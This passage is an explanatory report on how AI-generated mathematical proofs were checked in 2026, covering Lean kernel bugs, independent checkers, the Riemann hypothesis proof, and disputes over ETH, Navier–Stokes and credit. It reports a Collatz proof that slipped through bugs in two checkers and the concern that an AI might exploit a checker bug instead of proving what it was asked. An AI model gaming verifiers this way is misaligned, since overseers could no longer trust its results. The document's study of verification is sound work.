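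Kumar's code had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda inspected the hidden expression, but the week-old copy had an unrelated bug that let it through. Comparator didn't protect against this either, according to the release note in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

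Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the use of a second checker. He compared it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

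Some evidence against this soon appeared. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they are not quite the case Paulson asked for, but they suggest that a second checker usually helps, as long as users keep it up to date. The Collatz proof relied on a different bug in each of two programs.

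A better defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, describes building one in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He writes that AI had become very good at finding bugs, and people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. He had not seen an AI do this to Lean unprompted. By October, Lean shipped with his checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that whenever con-leche accepts a body of mathematics, that mathematics has a model in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction unless set theory does.

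Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This circularity matters less than it seems to, because con-leche would be unsound only if the official kernel contained another bug and con-leche's correctness proof exploited it, presumably by accident. A more likely weakness is the software that compiles and runs con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share the same error.

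### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest test of these tools came when they were about a month old. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The zeta function ζ(s) encodes the distribution of the primes and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's other zeros have real part 1/2.

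Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version of the proof, which had run past 250,000 pages. Referees therefore could not review the proof in the usual way, and the claim depended entirely on the code.

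Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year earlier. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same trap as in Buzzard's Fermat example, and the excluded values then correctly start at −2. It also excludes s = 1 because ζ has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one.

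Four more theorems in the archive cover Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. The release supplied some of these statements itself, and those needed closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros off the critical line.

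Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run most of the machine checks by that evening. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists them with their logs. All the files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library. Lean's kernel then accepted every file in a separate replay.

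Sutherland also exported the finished proof as a 62-gigabyte data file. An export can't run code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with a program reading it. Nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three minutes. A separate mode of con-leche confirmed that the five theorems were exactly those in the challenge file. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its default step limit in five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean found no error but couldn't accept the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition that it used.

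On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. They answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same export.

Some of the slowest runs were still unfinished the next morning, according to Maier. Lean's official kernel was still checking the export, and the main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was still in its last stage. The certification lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so either another team had finished that check or the certification claimed slightly more than had been shown. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the same kernel had already accepted every file in the replay.

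Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, which also passed on November 21. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Comparator matched all five statements and that six kernels accepted this version after five hours. That run finished, so the theorems no longer depend on any unfinished check of the longer proof. It confirmed that Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

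Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. That would be a serious conflict of interest if others had to rely on the agent's report of the results, but both published what others need to repeat the checks. Sutherland's page gives commands for testing the export on any computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, which allowed an unusually direct comparison with ordinary reading. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge's proof was far harder to read than Masullo's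 but much easier to verify.

A certificate doesn't persuade everyone. A supposed debunking of Alpöge's proof spread widely online, and *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) criticises the people who amplified it. Anyone who doubts the result now has to identify a false step that all these checkers missed, or explain how Mathlib's statement differs from Riemann's.

### When both sides have Lean code

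A critic can also use a successful Lean check misleadingly, as happened in an earlier dispute. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called L(Γ), from any countable group Γ (a group is roughly a system of symmetries). In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group when the group satisfies two technical conditions. To refute this, OpenAI needed two different groups that satisfy these conditions and have the same algebra.

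Its groups combine an abelian group D, in which the order of addition doesn't matter, with a group H that acts on D. Zhou (2026), in *ICC Property (T) Groups without W*-Superrigidity*, explains why this works. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a certain space built from D, but not on how those points are added, so OpenAI could keep H and change D. In one version of D, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements need four copies to sum to zero. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so only the second combined group contains an element of order four, which means the two groups are different.

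In a September paper, Nielsen called the disproof invalid. In the abstract, quoted by Mastodon user TheHigherGeometer (2026), Nielsen claimed to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found "two independent paths to failure", and formalised both in Lean with no errors and no use of "sorry". Nielsen concluded that the conjecture "remains open".

Both sides could now say that Lean had accepted their code. If Lean is sound, it can't prove two contradictory statements, so two valid proofs must be about different things. Compiling Nielsen's code shows at most that the obstructions are true as he wrote them. Whether they apply to OpenAI's groups is Buzzard's first question applied to Nielsen's code, and a person has to answer it by comparing the definitions.

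The strongest reply is that the conjecture fails even without OpenAI's example. By July 27, before OpenAI's announcement, Zhou had a preliminary manuscript with a different counterexample, which keeps both D and H and changes only how H acts. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find it, but Zhou checked the argument himself and verified selected parts in Lean. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, which Anthropic hosts, gives a third pair of groups. Zhou's and OpenAI's constructions share a mechanism, so they are not completely independent evidence. But the shared part is a standard use of the Fourier transform, and Nielsen objected to the details of OpenAI's construction.

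The dispute seems to have ended there. Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. Nielsen's claim that the conjecture remains open was wrong.

### What Lean does not check

A valid Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, but the accompanying paper can still be wrong. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, but *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not correspond. An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, even if it has replaced a doubtful step with a different argument that works, so anyone relying on the written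 proof still has to read it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. The result matters less for a single theorem, where experts can read the formal statement and agree on what it means.

A paper may also include results that its code doesn't prove. On December 4, OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct "exotic" spheres, which have the same overall shape as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different notion of smoothness. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the papers say there are infinitely many. One is enough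 to refute the conjecture, but checking the infinite family would take either more Lean code or human readers.

A formal proof does not have to explain anything. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard wrote on Xena that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from it, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem. The Riemann proof removed far more doubt, but at first nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein began a guide with help from several AI models, and it reached 265 pages within two days. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality about sums over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not yet prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an outline of the argument, also places most of the difficulty in a single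 estimate about primes. The later steps, which turn that estimate into a statement about zeros, are much better understood.

Lean also doesn't check whether ideas are properly credited. A formal proof has to invoke every library theorem it uses, but it can use an idea without naming whoever had it first. Experts who read the paper containing OpenAI's ten August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent work without citing it properly, a problem they could find only by knowing the literature.

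Checking a proof doesn't show who found it, as with OpenAI's theorems about prime gaps. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof, but the Lean code can't confirm that.

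## Organising human review of results released by AI companies

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to confirm what it proves and work out why the argument works. Without Lean code, they have to check everything. During 2026 OpenAI tried several ways of getting outsiders to do this. In May it showed one short proof to a few specialists before announcing it. In early October it released hundreds of papers at once, after an outside group advised it on how to release them. Three weeks later it published a single result and let three experts organise a public examination. Anthropic had its own proof of that result and appointed no outside reviewers.

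### Nine mathematicians and one short proof

OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture on May 20. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, appeared the same day. It gives their own version of the proof, followed by a signed comment from each of them.

OpenAI chose reviewers who knew the relevant mathematics. Two of its staff asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he was familiar with the algebraic number theory in it. Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on the problem. Thomas Bloom runs the main website on Erdős's problems and had reason to be wary of OpenAI's claims. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. As the Substack writer vzocca recounts in *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom found that the model had only located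 solutions other people had already published.

The reviewers saw the model's proof, and at least some of them read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. The model had generated the mathematics in one go, and people had then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing before the reviewers read it.

Erdős placed n points in a carefully scaled square grid and got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance one, for some constant c. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. His grid points are numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model used larger number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and looked for numbers u whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding such a u to a point moves every coordinate by a distance of one.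 So if you take the points in a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each, you get a set in the plane with many unit distances. The set has at most Aᶠ points and at least about Bᶠ unit pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as f grows.

Will Sawin, another of the nine, simplified the construction of the numbers u. The model had built them from many primes, but he saw that one prime was enough. With this change, the complete proof took only a few pages. In that version the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough for a disproof. Sawin soon raised the margin to about 0.014.

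The group's nine members did not all check the solution independently. Litt writes that he quickly convinced himself it was correct, while Timothy Gowers says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment and instead discusses what the result implies about AI. But the group published a proof they understood, which was more useful than endorsing OpenAI's file because any number theorist could read it without trusting them or OpenAI. *Beyond the Library* (2026) supports their verdict. It describes a 14,831-line Lean version that takes two older theorems as given. Its developers compared the statements of both theorems with the original sources by hand.

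Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the proof's reviewers, pointed out that the result does not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong, and that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. Victor Wang thought the checking had gone smoothly because the argument was short. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

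### Hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI soon had far too many results to find nine specialists for each. It began training another internal model on August 28, and on September 21 it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that this model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and Wood from the May paper and the physicist Edward Witten. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer, a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". The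 group's task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results, so its involvement did not certify the proofs.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It then advises companies that produce significant results anyway to release them responsibly. It also restates the old norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves, and take responsibility for it.

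OpenAI published the results on October 6. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the release as following AGMAI's recommendation. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise. Each account leaves out half of AGMAI's advice, which was that the testing should stop and that companies should release what they already had.

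Counts of the release vary. Aaronson gave 372 in the days after it. By late October the figure was probably 377, since the Lean file for OpenAI's next major result is numbered 378. On November 12 the count on the Xena blog was 722 papers. The smaller figures probably count numbered results and the larger one manuscripts, since some results have more than one manuscript. Later additions may also explain part of the gap. This is a guess, because Aaronson uses "results" and "papers" interchangeably and neither blog explains the difference.

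By November 12 a sign error had led to three retractions, less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code. The true error rate among those papers could be much higher, because readers can only report errors in papers they have worked through. Babai's mistake went unnoticed for fourteen months, even though it was in a single famous paper that experts were keen to read.

Some of the papers were very hard to read. One, which comes with a Lean certificate, proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also thought many of the citations were irrelevant. To learn the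 basic properties of one central component, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which pieced them together from claims scattered through the text. Her husband, Aaronson, wrote that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by any human yet.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next big result went to named reviewers, but on quite different terms from those in May. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger.

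On October 26 OpenAI announced that the hypothesis was false, and Anthropic published its own refutation within about a day. Each company says its model found the algorithm on October 16. Both papers give a running time of roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). An algorithm this fast would refute the hypothesis because log log n/√log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c > 0.

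In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every setting of the variables whenever the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so reviewers can't test the result by running the algorithm and have to check the proof instead.

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. The fullest account of the arrangement is Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Science*. The three took no payment, which raises a question about incentives, and signed no confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's first version of the paper was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it, which was nearly all the time between the discovery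 and the announcement.

In an open letter to theoretical computer scientists, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the reviewers warned that their names might appear in connection with OpenAI's release and invited others to take part. When they opened the public examination on a blog, they added, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." They needed to say this because the names of three eminent experts were public before the examination had properly begun, whereas in May the reviewers' names had appeared on a finished proof. The reviewers proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026, and a conference may follow in 2027.

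Both companies had Lean proofs, but OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker theorem than its paper does, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. The fraction still shrinks to zero, so the weaker bound also refutes ETH. Novaknown notes that OpenAI named nobody who had compared its formal statement with the paper. But Szeider had already examined that statement by October 27 and, without judging the proof, found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

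Anthropic's Lean code proves its main theorem, which gives the same running time as OpenAI's paper, but there was a weakness in how the work was reviewed. According to Anthropic's paper, which Novaknown quotes, AI models wrote the Lean proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Copies of a model probably miss the same errors, so a second copy's approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's. This hardly matters for the individual steps, because Lean checks them, but it does matter for whether the formal statement matches the paper. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew of no person who had checked that match, though it kept the statement file short so that readers could.

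Volunteers did much of the remaining work. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that they replayed both Lean proofs under independent checkers. Totó Busnello read both formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. On October 26, Carlos Toledo noticed that the Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. The step from one to the other was informal. By November 6, he had reported machine-checked arguments, written by Claude agents, that closed the gap for both companies. Toledo lists what these arguments leave open, including whether the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook one.

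Other researchers found simpler proofs of the result. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that sacrificed the best running time for simplicity. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained". *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. Short proofs similarly helped settle the Bieberbach conjecture by giving ordinary specialists something they could check.

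The reviewers had not issued a verdict by November 28 or set a date for one. Impagliazzo had told Science that "this is not 100% certain". Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but wrote two days after the announcement that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". Later work showed that he was right. Lean accepted two proofs, volunteers closed the gap between the machine models, and people have since written much simpler arguments. Novaknown observed that no person had confirmed either company's proof, but this applies to the original papers, and the case against ETH no longer depends on those alone. The reviewers can still check OpenAI's sharper bound and explain how its argument works.

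### How many hours a large release needs

The reading required for a release like the one on October 6 can be roughly estimated by assuming that each of the 722 papers gets one reader and that each reader can spare four hours a week for 40 weeks, or 160 hours a year. The times per paper come from Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors, with six weeks of full-time refereeing counted as 240 hours.

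| Time per paper | Total for 722 papers | Readers needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | about 6,500 hours | 41 |
| 50 hours | about 36,000 hours | 226 |
| 240 hours | about 173,000 hours | 1,083 |

Using the count of 372 would roughly halve every figure. The figures in the first row are probably far too low for papers that solve famous problems in unfamiliar ways, especially if they are badly written. Even the last row looks manageable for mathematics as a whole, but mathematicians can't all review the same papers. A specialist in fluid equations can do little to check a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and only a handful of people may be able to follow some proofs.

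Complexity theorists had a particularly large number of new results to read in the autumn. OpenAI's October release included the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The refutations of ETH came three weeks later. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic released separate papers, hours apart, proving that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two results, which give lower bounds on the size of the circuits needed to compute a quantity called the permanent. Anthropic's bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) is stronger than OpenAI's bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)).

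Lean greatly reduces the work of checking correctness. If a specialist spent two hours comparing the formal statement with the paper for each of the 290 results that have Lean code, the comparison would still take 580 hours. Some statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions and would take far longer, and the comparison wouldn't help anyone understand the proofs.

Reviewing also takes experts' time away from research. Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as many hours looking for a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture as they spent on the model's solution, they would have found one. She adds that without the model's claim, nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Checking usually takes much less work than discovery, as vzocca notes, but frequent and subtle errors could erase that difference.

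### Who should make the papers readable

The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and accused OpenAI of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. A human author who submits an incomprehensible proof usually has to explain it before anyone will read it, as de Branges did in Leningrad. When a company publishes hundreds of papers that its own staff may not understand, academics have to explain them, and they can't easily ignore a paper that may have solved the problem they work on. In TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, researchers call the releases a "giant bomb" and the pace "psychologically taxing", though some also welcome the results.

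Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the releases on a podcast in October. He said that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". If a company holds a proof back, other people may waste years on a problem that the company knows it has solved.

Aaronson thinks asking companies to leave open problems alone is untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, including a hated corporation. He sees no argument that restraint would serve the wider public rather than some mathematicians' careers, and he doubts anyone could enforce it once ordinary subscribers have models this capable. He compares the association's complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those identities. He also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

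Aaronson is right that nobody owns an open problem. That justifies solving problems and publishing the answers, but it has little bearing on who should make the answers readable. Hardy could also write to Ramanujan and ask what he meant. OpenAI showed with the ETH paper that it could do some of the rewriting itself. At ten days per result, one team would need about ten years to rewrite all 372, so the company would have to employ many teams or publish more slowly. That is a real burden, but readers take it on if OpenAI leaves the rewriting to them.

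Universities could also reward people for reviewing these results. In October, 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard for a summit on research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends adjusting incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes, and expanding the ways mathematicians publish exposition. It suggests approaches to reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt immediately, but recognises that many of the changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads.

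## From a correct result to a claim about the model

People who agree that an AI-generated theorem is true can still disagree about what the model did. It may have found the answer in an old paper or followed a mathematician's plan. It may have tried only this problem, or tried a thousand and solved only this one.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for describing what AI tools can do: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. A proof supplies only one task and a correct answer. Outsiders also need to know what the answer cost, how much people helped, how often the model failed, who picked the problem, and whether somebody had already solved it.

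### Answers that already existed

The October 2025 announcement about ten Erdős problems went wrong in what it claimed about GPT-5. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. In a post he later deleted, Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published.

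Checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake, because the solutions were correct. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems.

Amateurs made the same mistake that winter. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

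Their next success, Problem 728, held up better. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one here and found none. Given that record, the failed search is decent evidence that the solution was new. People also had to work out which problem the model had solved, since the website's version was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear.

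### New theorems from old ideas

A theorem can be new even if most of the ideas behind it are not. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". One result was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table as accurately as you like. Mathematicians had wondered since about 1999 whether every group is sofic.

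The Rényi Institute (2026), where Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof depends heavily on two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Kun showed that if finite graphs approximate a group with a rigidity condition called property (T), they split, after small changes, into highly connected pieces called expanders. Kun and Andreas Thom then proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander puts strong restrictions on certain related groups. Astra found a way to match up the separate pieces and extract one expander to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then used a group that breaks the restrictions, which gives a contradiction if every group is sofic.

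Scott reports in *AI Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean* that Kun called the announcement's sweeping language "rather comical". OpenAI later changed the wording without adding a correction note. Its manuscript had named both earlier results as principal inputs, so specialists could see that the work relied on them, while everyone else read that there had been no earlier progress. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed "the big PR machine".

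The correction changes what the result shows about Astra. Astra supplied the missing step in an approach that Kun and Thom had already taken a long way, but the original wording suggests that everyone had been stuck for years until Astra solved the problem. Supplying that step is still impressive, and Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

The sphere-packing result in the same batch had a more basic attribution problem. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own.

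### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search can't find work that nobody has published. Thom and a colleague had spent months working with ChatGPT on the expander-matching problem, the step that Astra later solved. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether Astra could have read them while it was working. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom thinks the reply dealt only with direct access. On June 29 he had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats, but that didn't cover earlier ones. He has not claimed to have proof, and in September he asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

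By then a larger dispute had started over the same question. On September 8, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs that solutions of several fluid equations can blow up, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Their proofs allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Hours later OpenAI announced its blow-up proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, and that proof also uses a smooth force.

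OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems with million-dollar prizes. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents, copies of the model working together, proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first ones had started. The company says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that anonymised data from the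 pair's use of its products could have improved its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

Buckmaster's account raises doubts about the timing and the method. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. He says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He also says OpenAI first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned only in later discussion that a whole team had been working on it. Live Science quotes him as saying that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and he doesn't accuse anyone of it.

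The forced approach is weaker evidence of a leak than it may seem. The official prize problem has four versions, and the two that ask for a disproof allow a force. OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents, so some agents would have tried the forced versions even without a leak. The approach also had a public source. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls those two the heroes of the story.

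But OpenAI itself says the rumour helped. Anyone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that current methods may be enough, which is valuable to know before spending a fortune on it. The claim "The model solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours" leaves out that people decided to start, and to keep going, using information the model hadn't produced.

Different records would settle different parts of the dispute. Dated prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes should show when the winning approach appeared and whether a person suggested it. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts. Access logs could show whether anyone opened the pair's sessions. A copy of the agents' cached internet would show what they could read.

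The question of training data is harder to settle, because removing a user's identity from a chat can also remove the means of tracing it. But Buckmaster and Alpöge still have their drafts and could give them to an outside examiner, who could search the training data for distinctive passages and lemmas. A match would show that the model had trained on their work, though not that the work had helped. To find out whether it helped, OpenAI would have to train a version without the drafts and run it again, which would probably cost too much.

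Lean is less useful here than it was for checking the proof, because a dated file can show who had a theorem first but not where somebody else got an idea. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, observes that both teams used Lean proofs as a "time-stamp", to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge verified their Euler proof on August 22, and OpenAI accepts that they were first with that result.

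### How much people guided the search

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified in November, took months of work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that by September 8 an unreleased research version of Claude had already made a major improvement on decades-old work on the problem. The full proof came more than ten weeks later. Alpöge, an expert number theorist, says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof therefore shows what Claude can do with prolonged expert guidance, but not that it would have proved the hypothesis if given only the problem statement.

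OpenAI's October results reportedly came from a single prompt each. If so, they are better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though none is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. But a model given a single prompt may still have had a lot of help. The prompt may contain the key idea or start thousands of agents, and staff may have tried fifty prompts and reported only the one that worked.

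Even the tone of a prompt can matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. Another user who typed in only the problem might well have failed, even though this wording isn't mathematical guidance in the usual sense.

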